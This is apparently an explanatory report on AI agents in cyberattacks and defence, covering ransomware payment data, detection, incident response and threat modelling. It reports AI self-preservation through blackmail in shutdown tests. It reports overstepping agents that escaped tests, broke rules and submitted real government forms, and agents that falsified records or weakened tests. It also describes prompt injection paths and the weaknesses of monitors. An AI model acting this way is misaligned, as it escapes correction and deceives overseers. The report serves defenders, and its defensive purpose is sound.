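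Agents could also bring encryption back. Coveware says groups have recently shifted towards theft alone partly because of the labour encryption requires, and it expects some to return to simpler methods of disruption because payments for stolen data are unpredictable. If agents made encryption reliable and less laborious, crews would have less reason to give it up. JADEPUFFER required little labour from its operator, but it was not reliable.

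### What payments and victim counts show

Cheaper attacks should lead to more victims and smaller ones, and more persuasive threats should lead a larger share of them to pay. The number of publicly named victims has risen. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point counted 2,830 victims on leak sites in the third quarter of 2026, the most on record. GuidePoint's separate count was 2,760, up 75% from a year earlier.

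Payments have not followed the same pattern. The available figures cover different groups of victims, so the differences between rows don't show a trend.

| Data | Victims covered | Share who paid | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Payments traced on blockchains | 28% | About $820 million in total |
| Sophos, 2026 | Surveyed organisations with encrypted data (share who paid) | 48% | Median $769,000 |
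| Coveware, third quarter of 2026 | Its own cases | Just over 20% | Median $400,000; average $1,025,278 |
| GuidePoint, third quarter of 2026 | 29 negotiations | Just under 21% | Average $321,000 |

The Chainalysis figures come from The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Chainalysis initially traced $813 million for 2024, so the total barely changed in 2025 while claimed attacks rose by 50%. Criminals therefore collected about a third less per claimed attack. The 2025 total will probably rise as Chainalysis identifies more payments, but the 2024 total also rose later, to $892 million.

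The share of GuidePoint's extorted clients who paid fell from 50% to just under 21% in a year, but only six clients paid in the latest quarter. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 40%. Coveware's payment rates rose slightly from the previous quarter, which it regards as normal variation near historic lows. If criminals are using models to write better threats, payment rates do not yet show an effect.

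The amounts paid also don't show a steady move towards smaller victims. The median payment reported by Coveware halved in the second quarter and then rose by 167% in the third, while the average rose and then fell. A few cases can change these figures so much that a single quarter is weak evidence about agents.

The rise in named victims is also partly misleading, because groups often remove victims who pay, so a fall in payments can look like a rise in attacks. Suppose criminals attack 1,000 companies and publish the names of all those that refuse to pay. If half of them pay, 500 names appear. If only 21% pay, 790 names appear, an increase of 58% from the same number of attacks. The real effect is probably smaller, since GuidePoint's cases are unusually severe and groups don't follow this rule consistently.

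Other causes could explain much of the remaining increase. Check Point counted 117 active groups, up from 91 in the previous quarter, including 42 that had never named a victim before. Agents may have helped newcomers get started, but police action has also broken up older groups, and their affiliates have moved elsewhere. One group, DeadLock, apparently published a batch of old cases. The monthly figures don't match the spread of agents closely either. September had the fewest victims of the quarter, 824, although that was when British officials began to see a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Victims can take weeks to appear on a leak site, so the fourth quarter will be a better test.

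GuidePoint also expects small organisations to suffer losses more often, and it advises revising risk models that assume attackers are limited by effort. Revising them is a sensible precaution given the 2026 cases, although the payment data can't yet confirm GuidePoint's prediction.

### An agent that blackmails on its own account

In all these cases, someone apparently used the agent to make money. A company's own agent could also blackmail someone without any criminal involved, for example to stop an administrator from shutting it down. That would be an overstepping agent, and it might not demand money.

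So far the evidence comes from simulations. YAC News' *AI now hacks on its own* (2026) reports that leading models chose blackmail in tests to avoid being shut down, and Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on its original tests of this behaviour. A simulation that gives a model a damaging secret and a reason to use it can show that the model is capable of blackmail, but not how often a business agent would face that situation or whether the model would behave the same way in a real one.

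The results are still worth taking seriously, even though the situations were artificial. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not blackmail anyone, but some of them knowingly broke rules to reach a goal in a test that was not designed to tempt them.

An agent could blackmail someone only if it had access to compromising information and a way to send a threat. Many email assistants have both. A company can reduce the risk by limiting which mailboxes an agent can read and requiring approval for messages it hasn't been asked to send. Administrators should also be able to shut the agent down and revoke its credentials through a system it can't access. A threat could then stop a shutdown only by influencing the person who has to order it.

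## Can defenders see an agent attack and stop it in time?

An administrator can shut down an agent only after someone notices that it is causing harm. An attacker's agent tends to produce a lot of conspicuous activity, but it may finish before anyone responds. A hijacked or overstepping agent can be harder to notice because it may make one harmful request that looks like all the others it made that day.

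### What each case leaves to be seen

Once researchers have a sample of malware, a scanner can look for the same file or pattern of behaviour on every machine a company owns. This doesn't help against an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, so defenders needed other methods long before agents appeared.

An attacker's agent may leave no malicious file, but it usually leaves a long trail of attempts. Most of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face intrusion failed. Failed requests help defenders because established software rarely requests anything it isn't permitted to access. *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) reports that agentic offensive frameworks trade stealth for speed, at least for now.

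A hijacked agent already has valid credentials from the company, so the log entry for a fraudulent payment can have the same form as one for a genuine payment. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that such logs delay detection. They add that companies typically tune detection tools to recognise normal behaviour, so a thief who uses an agent's stolen identity can go unnoticed until someone confirms that something is wrong.

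An agent that oversteps its task can be even harder to spot, because there is no hostile email or stolen key to find. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model asked to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and Anthropic disclosed them in October. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. A careless applicant could easily submit an incomplete form, so the forms alone gave the department little reason to suspect an agent.

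| Case | What may stand out | Why defenders may miss it | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional malware | A known file or a familiar pattern of behaviour | The file is new, or the intruder doesn't use one | The file and its traces on the machine |
| Attacker's agent | Bursts of activity, many failures, odd use of credentials | It may finish before anyone reads the alert | Login, network and cloud records |
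| Hijacked agent | A payment or message that doesn't fit the task | The credentials are valid and the permissions allow the action | The agent's task and what it read before acting |
| Overstepping agent | An action outside the task | The permissions allow it, and there is no attacker to look for | The agent's task and the effect on other systems |

### Signs of an automated intrusion

The FBI names three general signs that an agent is carrying out an attack: it makes decisions at high speed, rapidly modifies failed requests, and uses credentials it has just discovered.

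The first two signs distinguish software from people better than they distinguish hostile software from a company's own. The invoice agent also works quickly, and it will probably retry a failed search for a purchase order with different terms. A company that runs many agents may see both signs all day. The third sign is more useful, because the company decides which credentials its agents receive. If an agent uses a key that nobody issued to it, something is wrong in any of the three cases.

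CISA advises defenders to watch for bursts of activity, disabled security tools, and outgoing traffic that doesn't fit a system's normal work. Normal traffic is easy to define for a payroll server that contacts two banks, but much harder for an agent that browses the web.

Existing security products can already check for much of this activity. Elastic, which sells security-monitoring software, compared the publicly known stages of the attack on Hugging Face with detection rules that its customers could already switch on. It found relevant rules for several stages, including the initial break-in, the theft of credentials and the movement between groups of machines. The agents worked unusually fast and took unusually many actions, but they followed a familiar path through the network.

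Elastic recommends looking for four outcomes:

- A program that processes data or serves web pages starts another program it has no normal reason to run.
- Something collects passwords or keys.
- Someone uses those credentials in an unusual way.
- A new or AI-related program contacts an unfamiliar destination.

These outcomes matter whoever causes them, so Elastic advises companies to keep the rules on even for approved agents. A company that exempted its own agents to reduce false alarms would be less likely to notice if an outsider hijacked one.

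Hugging Face's responders also noticed habits that suggested an agent rather than a careful person, such as repeating an action that had already succeeded. Elastic treats such habits as context for an investigation and advises against blocking activity because of them alone.

The comparison shows that defenders know how to detect some of the behaviour in the attack, but not that Elastic's customers would have stopped it. Elastic worked from public accounts, replayed the attack with mock data, and doesn't claim to cover everything the agents tried. A rule that would have raised an alarm during the attack may also raise many false alarms in an ordinary week.

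### How long defenders have

The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives*, a guide to protecting essential services, collects security firms' figures on how fast intruders work. One firm found that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached. Another found that data theft took 72 minutes in the fastest quarter of the intrusions it investigated that year. The second firm also found that attackers began scanning for a new flaw within 15 minutes of its announcement.

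These figures don't separate agents from people, but they predate the rise in AI-assisted attacks that officials reported in autumn 2026, so defenders were already short of time when people did most of the work. Agents can take longer than these figures might suggest. Those that attacked Hugging Face took up to 13 hours to get from one machine to administrator access across several groups of machines.

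Dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and its detection, was probably four to six days in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack began on 9 July, and on Thursday 16 July the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. Detecting the agents within 24 hours of their first command would have been much better, but they would already have had administrator access by then.

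The attack was busiest on a Saturday. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

Average dwell time can fall without any improvement in defence, because extortionists reveal themselves when they send a ransom demand, and they may simply send it sooner. The measure also doesn't fit an agent that oversteps its permissions, since there is no intruder. A company could instead measure how long an agent's first unauthorised action goes undetected.

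### A thousand false alarms for ten true ones

Suppose a company's people and agents carry out a million actions a day, 10 of which are malicious. A detector catches 99% of malicious actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate ones. On an average day it raises 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 true alarms and 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false ones. The chance that any particular alarm is real is:

9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

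This is called the base-rate problem. Legitimate actions outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a very low error rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. At five minutes per alarm, checking a day's alarms takes 84 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people. Analysts who find that 99 alarms in 100 are false may also start to dismiss the real ones.

| Change to the detector | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
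|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Catch every malicious action | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Wrongly flag 0.01% instead of 0.1% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| Check only the 8,000 actions that nobody can undo | 9.9 | 8 | 55% |

Checking fewer actions reduces the workload most, while catching the last 1% of malicious actions barely changes it. The 8,000 in the final row comes from Anthropic's finding that about 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. All 10 malicious actions are assumed to be among them. If only half were, the company would never check the other five.

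Grouping alarms by session can help even more. Suppose the million actions are divided into 10,000 sessions of 100 actions each, and the company investigates only sessions with at least three alarms. If false alarms occur at random, only one or two legitimate sessions a day will have that many. An intruder who carries out all 10 malicious actions in one session will almost certainly set off at least three. The company then has two or three sessions to investigate instead of a thousand alarms. The improvement is smaller in practice, because one unusual but legitimate job can set off many false alarms.

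The same rule would miss nearly all the malicious actions if they came from ten hijacked agents that each made one bad payment, because each session would usually have only one alarm. An attacker's agent normally needs many steps to get from a company's website to its bank account, which gives defenders many chances to notice it. A hijacked invoice agent is already connected to the payment system, so it may need only one step.

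Hugging Face used a language model to sort security alerts, and the connections between them revealed the attack. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, describes defenders using AI in similar ways, to analyse network traffic and to search large amounts of network data quickly.

### Telling a user's action from an agent's

Suppose a log shows that the accounts department's service account paid a software vendor $4,800 at 14:02. The entry would be the same whether a clerk made the payment, an agent made it at a clerk's request, an outsider hijacked the agent, the agent overstepped, or a thief copied the account's key.

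To tell them apart, an investigator needs five linked records.

| Record | What it should contain | What it would reveal about the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which person or agent acted, and for whom | Whether a clerk, an agent or someone with a copied key made the request |
| Task | What the agent's user or trigger asked it to do | Whether the task was to process an invoice or renew a contract |
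| Tool call | The exact request, including the amount and recipient | Whether the agent chose this vendor and this sum |
| Approval | Who or what allowed the action, and what they saw | Whether someone approved a new contract or only a routine bill |
| Effect | What changed in the system that received the request | Whether the money left the account and the contract began |

The identity record often fails first, because many companies run their agents under shared accounts. The other four records may then be accurate but not show who acted.

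The record of what an action did should come from the system it affected, such as the bank or the contract database. An agent's own report isn't enough, as the unsupported backup claim in the JADEPUFFER attack showed.

Even with all five records, an investigator might not be able to tell a hijacked agent from one that overstepped, because the records could show an invoice task followed by an unauthorised renewal in both cases. The difference may lie in what the agent read beforehand, so the company should also keep the emails, web pages and memories that the harness gave to the model.

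CISA advises organisations to copy their logs to a separate platform and protect them from tampering. This also guards against agents that falsify their own records, as some did during the attack on Hugging Face.

The FBI recommends keeping login and administrative logs for at least 90 days, but results from Trojan Hippo Bench suggest that a memory planted in an agent could last longer. A company that deleted its records after 90 days could then discover a theft but have no record of the email that caused it. It would make sense to keep records of what entered an agent's memory for as long as the agent keeps the memory.

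### Deciding what happens before an alarm

A quick alarm is of little use if nobody can act on it in time. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, points out that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a live system offline still takes an hour. If an intruder needs 72 minutes to steal a company's data and an alarm sounds after 10, a company that takes an hour to decide what to do and five minutes to do it will act three minutes too late. An automatic response could stop the intruder about an hour before the theft is complete.

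The FBI therefore recommends automating core containment actions, including revoking compromised credentials and isolating affected systems. Staff then review what happened and take any further action. OpenAI's enterprise guide is more cautious and limits automated response to bounded actions the company has approved in advance. CISA tells organisations to designate people who may carry out preapproved, tested containment actions.

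All three recommend that a company decide what it will allow before an incident begins. They differ over how much software should do on its own, but the FBI's guide partly reconciles their positions. It advises companies to start with narrow, reversible automatic actions and to write down what the responder on duty may do without asking. The person in charge of an essential service still decides on any action that could interrupt it. That person specifies in advance when they would take the service offline and who decides if nobody can reach them.

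A short calculation shows why the size of the action matters. Let *q* be the chance that an alarm is real, *H* the harm that acting on a real alarm would prevent, and *C* the cost of acting on a false one. An automatic action is worthwhile when:

*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *C*

If only 1% of alarms are real, *H* has to be about 100 times *C*. Ending one session might waste $20 of work, so doing so is worthwhile if a real attack would cost more than about $2,000. Taking a customer website offline might cost $100,000, so a real attack would have to threaten a loss of about $10 million. Better detection lets a company automate stronger responses. With the detector that checks only irreversible actions, 55% of alarms are real, so taking the website offline would be worthwhile to prevent a loss of about $81,000.

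A company can't limit its response to one agent if its agents share an account. Japan's AI Safety Institute also warns that organisations may misjudge how far an incident has spread and suspend entire systems unnecessarily. It argues that existing incident-response methods don't deal adequately with AI systems whose reasons for acting nobody can observe.

For some industrial and safety systems, the FBI considers a restricted mode, such as one that admits only known users, safer than a full stop.

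Containment can also appear to have worked when it hasn't. The FBI warns that blocking an account's new logins may not end sessions already open, just as stopping an agent doesn't revoke authority it has passed to other services. It suggests opening a session on a practice account, disabling the account, then checking that the session ends and that other users can keep working. The same test should cover the tokens and service accounts that software uses.

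Roth doubts that faster detection can close the gap and argues for "defensive minimalism", reducing what attackers can reach to the few capabilities people need for their jobs. The company's response time then matters less because, for example, defenders don't have to stop an agent within 72 minutes from changing suppliers' bank details if it has no ability to change them.

### Investigating with AI

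After detecting the July intrusion, Hugging Face gave analysis agents the attackers' action log, which had more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face had first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work. The analysis required submitting large amounts of real attack material, and the safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download), on its own machines. This also kept the attack data and the credentials it contained on the company's systems.

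Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run on their own machines before an incident. This advice suits its business, which hosts open models, but defenders can easily check it by giving their preferred model the records of an old incident and seeing whether the provider allows the analysis. Hugging Face also reported the problem to the providers, which may have changed their safeguards since July.

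An attacker's text can end up in these logs, so an agent that reads them is exposed to prompt injection too. That agent can do most of its work with read-only copies of the logs and no power to delete evidence, change permissions or send messages outside the company.

### The October 2026 practices for agents that overstep

In October 2026, three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents do things nobody told them to do. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all reported that their models had escaped from test environments and reached real organisations. Earlier in October, according to Hoefer, the White House's new AI task force had said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately.

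The agencies call these events control incidents. In a control incident, an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take, and those actions break the limits that define its task or keep it under human oversight. The overstepping agent closely fits this definition. The actions don't have to involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions, so the subscription renewal could qualify if it were large enough. The agencies also define a near miss, in which an agent could foreseeably have caused a control incident but didn't.

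Prompt injection falls outside the definition because the agencies treat an attacker's hidden text as an instruction. Responders may not know at first whether an agent is overstepping or has been hijacked. If an invoice agent starts paying the wrong account, they should stop the payments first and then work out the cause.

The ten practices cover five stages. The right-hand column applies each one to the July 2026 attack.

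| Stage | Practice | What it could have meant in July |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Restrict the shared software store that agents used to exchange messages |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and staff readiness | Agree in advance which alerts should stop a test |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Look for message boards and unauthorised internet access |
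| Detect | 4. Validate and secure monitors | Check that agents can't alter the records the monitors use |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Keep the agents' transcripts and a separate log of their actions |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Stop the agents as well as repairing the system they had taken over |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Find out why the agents had escaped before restarting the tests |
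| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Contact Hugging Face as soon as OpenAI identified it as a victim |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Tell officials that the attackers were agents in a test |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Publish findings that other developers could use |

For the first practice, the agencies recommend giving agents only the access they need, stating each task's limits clearly, discarding infrastructure after one use, allowing network access only to approved destinations, and building a way to stop agents quickly. They tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. In July, the technical limits would have mattered more than clear instructions, which the agents knowingly disregarded.

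The second practice includes severity scores, drills, independent auditors and a channel for outsiders to report incidents. A reporting channel would probably not have helped Hugging Face, because it did not know whose agents had attacked it until OpenAI told it.

The seventh practice might have made the biggest difference, because OpenAI restarted its tests without removing the agents' reason to escape. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies want executives to be more involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project, after staff tell them the risks.

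Monitoring is harder to fix. According to Johnson, METR's president Chris Painter told Congress that leading developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. The agencies caution against relying on AI alone and advise testing controls with both people and AI before using them. Developers want automated monitors because of the base-rate problem, but a monitor built on a model similar to those of the agents it watches may miss the same things they do.

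Nobody knows how many incidents these monitors have missed. Johnson reports that many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. That is a guess, but the published cases are only a minimum. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

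The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they say some may also apply to companies that use such agents. Guidance for those companies is still developing. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updates to its general incident-response guidelines as future work, along with monitoring, evidence collection and a clearer division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users. Meanwhile, a company that runs its agents on another firm's model should specify in the contract which records each side keeps and who can stop an agent at night or over a weekend.

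## How is a threat model for an agent drawn up?

A threat model for an agent starts with its task, because an action that suits one task can be a serious overreach in another. The steps below follow OpenAI's enterprise guide. Most would be familiar to anyone who has drawn up a threat model for a payment system. The main difference is that the team has to treat everything the agent reads as a possible influence on its actions.

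1. State the authorised task, including what it excludes.
2. List the agent's inputs according to how far the company trusts them.
3. List the agent's authority, meaning everything its credentials and tools allow.
4. Trace each path from a low-trust input, or from a mistake by the agent, to a consequential effect.
5. Find the independent boundary on each path.
6. Record what harm remains and who is responsible for it.
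7. Decide which changes will trigger a new review.

### A coding agent and a parser bug

In OpenAI's example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a parser, the part of a program that interprets incoming text or data. The code is in a private company repository. For this task, the agent may read the code, run company-approved tests, and submit a draft pull request, which is a proposed change that someone reviews before merging it into the main code. It may not bypass security controls or put code into production.

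The developer's request is the most trusted input. Even a private repository can contain text from outsiders, such as a customer's bug report or code that a colleague copied from a public project, so OpenAI treats the repository's content as low-trust. Tool descriptions, web documentation and stored memories also belong on the list of inputs.

The list of authority should record what the agent's credentials allow, which may be much more than the task needs. If the agent runs on the developer's laptop under the developer's login, it may be able to merge changes, open other repositories and reach production. The threat model for fixing the same small bug would then have to cover all of those actions.

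OpenAI traces an attack in which a repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved dependency (an outside software package that the program relies on) and disable a security test. Telling the agent to ignore such instructions is a weak defence because the model may not comply. Package and repository policies can block the unsafe changes even if the model attempts them, and the agent's credentials let it propose a fix but not merge one.

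The same steps produce other paths for all three cases:

| Case | Path | Independent boundary | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent | Text in the repository leads the agent to install an unapproved package | A package policy that the agent can't change | Wasted time, or harm from a compromised package on the approved list |
| Hijacked agent | The same text leads it to disable a security test | A repository rule that protects the test | A harmful proposal that a careless reviewer accepts |
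| Hijacked agent | Hidden instructions lead it to send private code to an outsider | A limit on outgoing traffic | A leak through a destination the limit allows |
| Overstepping agent | It can't fix the bug, so it weakens a test to make the fix appear to work | Tests that run outside the agent's reach, and review before merging | A plausible fix that hides the fault |
| Overstepping agent | It finds a stray password and uses it to put the fix into production | An isolated environment with no spare credentials, and separate approval for production | A delayed fix |
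| Attacker's agent | It steals the coding agent's token | A token that expires within an hour and opens only this repository | A stolen copy of the private code, or a false draft |
| Attacker's agent | It enters through an unrelated flaw in the company's network | None in this model; the company's ordinary defences have to stop it | Whatever those defences miss |

The last row shows the limit of a threat model for one agent. Restricting the coding agent doesn't stop an intruder who never interacts with it, so the company still needs a threat model for the rest of its network.

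Preventing several of the remaining harms depends on a reviewer reading the proposed change carefully. The team should record that dependence and name the person who accepts it.

OpenAI says the exercise is meant to distinguish an attempted action from a completed impact. It therefore advises placing harmful instructions inside otherwise useful test material and then checking the affected system. If the instructions tell the agent to install a package, for example, the agent may well try, and the team needs to know whether the package policy stopped it.

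### When to do it again

A threat model becomes outdated when the agent changes. OpenAI advises reviewing it again when the agent gains new tools, data access or autonomy, or runs in a new environment. OpenAI also counts a new action added to an existing tool as a change.

Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, call this gradual loss of accuracy threat model drift and consider it the main problem. It happens when, for example, developers add a tool, rewrite the system prompt or connect a new memory store, and nobody updates the threat model. Their remedy is an open-source program called TITO that scans the code whenever a developer proposes a change. It reports only the threats that the change introduces, so developers don't have to read old findings again, and it can block a change that creates a critical threat.

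The program, which Leath and Huang helped build, is limited because it works from code. An administrator who widens an agent's permissions on a settings page may change the threat model more than any developer's code change that month. A company would need a separate trigger for permission changes made outside the code.

### Does a review of each component miss the attack?

In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider (2026) objects that teams usually apply STRIDE, a list of six threat types from spoofing to elevation of privilege, to one part of a system at a time. He imagines an email assistant in which the mailbox requires a login, the retrieval system filters what it reads, only authorised staff can change the model's instructions, and the tools check permissions. Each part passes, but the assistant could still have a weakness like EchoLeak, which let an outsider's email expose private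 data through Microsoft's Copilot.

Such an attack uses each component as its designers intended, without forging an identity or breaking a login. The harm comes from the sequence of steps, which a review misses if it examines each component separately. Schneider adds that the attacker's words can also stay in memory and affect a decision much later, when the team may no longer connect the decision to those words.

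The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners agree that analysing an agent's components separately is not enough, because the risks often come from interactions between them. Baek and colleagues similarly criticise sorting threats by a single attribute, such as the component affected. For example, content from a hostile web page can corrupt an agent's reasoning, persist in its memory and later cause an unauthorised payment. Classifying that attack only as a "memory" threat leaves out how it reached the memory and what it did.

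OpenAI is more comfortable with the established methods and recommends STRIDE and MITRE's catalogues. It says the largest difference is in how a company thinks about agents. The company should treat an agent as an actor within the business, much like an employee, as well as a service that sends text to a model. OpenAI also advises starting with discrete components, because they are easier to model than a broad system.

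OpenAI and Schneider disagree less than they appear to. OpenAI wants teams to model the components first, then combine the models, trace paths across them, and test tools in combination. Schneider says that STRIDE reveals an EchoLeak-style weakness if the team applies it to the whole attack path. His complaint is therefore mostly about the habit of applying STRIDE to each component separately, which a team can change while still using STRIDE. OpenAI's advice still carries a practical risk, because a busy team may finish the components and never get to the paths.

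Treating the agent as an actor also helps a team find problems that don't involve an attack, which tracing attacks would miss. The invoice agent's subscription renewal is an example, and STRIDE has no category for it. A team is more likely to think of it if they ask what a hard-working but literal-minded new employee might do with the same access.

The agencies suggest a more formal method for the same problem, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which comes from safety engineering. The analyst begins with losses the organisation can't accept, then works out which instructions or actions could lead to them, including correct actions taken at the wrong time. The method doesn't depend on there being an attacker, so it suits agents that overstep their authority as well as agents that are hijacked. It takes more effort than a checklist, and the agencies give no results showing how well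 it works on agents.

### What each framework adds

Five other frameworks are alternatives or supplements to STRIDE. MITRE ATLAS, the companion to ATT&CK, catalogues how adversaries attack AI systems. The agencies recommend it for threat modelling but warn that it concentrates on the weaknesses of language models, so it may omit some attacks that only work on agents.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, lists ten risks in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications: goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. In May 2026 OWASP matched these risks to the requirements of AIUC-1, an audited security standard for agents. Schneider highlights its caution that a match "identifies relevance,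 not sufficiency", so a company can meet every matching requirement and still have an open attack path.

MAESTRO, from the Cloud Security Alliance, divides a system into seven layers, from the underlying model and its data up to the other agents and services it works with. Leath and Huang scanned a sample agent using the first three layers. Their program found nine threats. Four were of medium severity and would each have been easy to dismiss, but together they formed an unchecked route from a user's message to the company's database. The program also produced 204 recommendations, which few teams could act on without a way to choose between them.

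*Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) proposes two frameworks. ATFAA lists nine threats to agents, such as poisoned memory and floods of alerts that overwhelm reviewers, and matches each to a STRIDE category. SHIELD lists six defences against them: segmentation, monitoring for unusual behaviour, integrity checks, control over added privileges, tamper-resistant logs, and oversight that doesn't depend on one person or system. Narajala and Narayan acknowledge that the work is mainly theoretical and that the defences can slow systems down, raise false alarms and annoy users.

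The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners sort risks into five categories. Privilege risks come from excessive access. Design and configuration risks come from insecure setup. Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues a goal in ways nobody intended. Structural risks come from connections between agents and tools, for example when one agent makes up an answer and another accepts it as fact. Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out which decision caused an outcome.

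| Framework | What it adds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Six familiar types of threat to look for in any component or path | Overstepping agents, and combinations of permitted actions if the team checks only components |
| MITRE ATLAS | A shared catalogue of attacks on AI systems | Some attacks specific to agents, and failures with no attacker |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Agent-specific risks, including rogue agents and cascading failures | How one risk leads to another in a particular system |
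| MAESTRO | A check that the team hasn't skipped a layer of the system | Which of many recommendations to act on first |
| ATFAA with SHIELD | Defences matched to threats | Mistakes with no attacker, since its threats all involve manipulation; evidence from live systems |
| The agencies' five categories | Good coverage of overstepping and unclear responsibility | Measured effects that would help a company choose between the many recommended practices |

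*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. OWASP's agentic work scored highest, with 65.3% coverage, and five threats appeared in none of the frameworks. The frameworks were weakest on non-determinism, the possibility that an agent acts differently when given the same task twice. These scores are a rough guide at best, because a generative AI model drafted the list of threats and the ranking depends on which threats the researchers chose.

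Coverage is also a poor test of a framework, since a list can include every threat without helping anyone stop one. There is little direct evidence on whether frameworks help stop threats. *STRIDE-AI* (2026), which combines ATLAS, an OWASP list for language models and a NIST framework, reports that fixes made during its first case study cut attack success from 80% to 15%. One case can't show whether the improvement came from the framework or whether any careful review would have done as well.

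A small team could reasonably trace paths first, then use STRIDE and OWASP's ten risks to check each path for gaps, and add the agencies' behaviour category to cover mistakes that involve no attacker. Running all six frameworks would mostly produce the same findings under different names.

### What controls achieve and what they cost

A threat model is only useful if it changes what the agent can do. Most of these changes come from four preventive controls: credentials limited to one task, limits on outgoing traffic, isolation from other systems, and approval before consequential actions. Each can also block legitimate work.

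There are strong logical reasons to limit an agent's credentials to its task, but little evidence measuring the effect. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) compares an agent with broad authority to one limited to the actions and resources its task needed. With the limits, the attack success rate was 58.3 percentage points lower in one test design and 33.3 points lower in another. The test used one small model, and the estimates of the effect on usefulness are too uncertain to rule out a large gain or a large loss. Task-limited credentials also don't record what the agent has already done, so a credential that lets it pay a supplier once may let it pay the same supplier twice.

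*Bounded Agents* (2026) reports that limiting the authority agents receive and pass on reduced task completion by 8.6 percentage points. Most of the attacks that still worked looked like the task. If the user has asked the agent to update a scheduled payment, a limit on types of action will also allow an update that an attacker wants. The payment system would have to check the recipient as well.

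Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, tested six coding agents with their built-in controls switched on and off. They ran 2,500 trials with the same model, on coding tasks that contained hostile material but that the agent could still complete properly. Cutting network access reduced the rate of successful attacks from 57.1% to 0.8%, and a read-only mode reduced it from 8.3% to 0.8%. Both made the agents much less useful. Lists of permitted commands reduced usefulness only slightly, and agents with lists of forbidden commands were slightly more useful.

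| Control | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation (Zhu and colleagues) | 57.1% | 0.8% | 24.5 percentage points |
| Read-only mode (Zhu and colleagues) | 8.3% | 0.8% | 34.0 percentage points |
| Asking for approval instead of approving automatically (Zhu and colleagues) | 95.6% | 29.2% | Some loss |
| Limits on delegated authority (*Bounded Agents*) | Not comparable | Not comparable | 8.6 percentage points |

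The starting rates differ widely, so the table doesn't rank the controls. It can help a company decide whether a control is worth having. Let *a* be the share of tasks in which the agent meets an attack, *H* the harm from a successful one, and *v* the value of a completed task. Network isolation prevents 56.3 percentage points of attack success and loses 24.5 points of usefulness, so it is worthwhile when:

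*a* × 0.563 × *H* > 0.245 × *v*

If one task in 1,000 is attacked and a completed task is worth $50, isolation pays for itself when a successful attack would cost more than about $22,000. For read-only mode, the threshold is about $227,000. A leak of a company's main product code could easily cost more than $22,000, while damage to one developer's test files would cost less than either threshold.

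Zhu and colleagues also found that agents could sometimes get around a control. A rule may forbid one command while another tool has the same effect, so a team should test every route it can find to the protected operation. A company also cannot assume that the controls are on. Zhu and colleagues reviewed 40 coding agents, and of the security mechanisms they confirmed, about half were off until the user switched them on.

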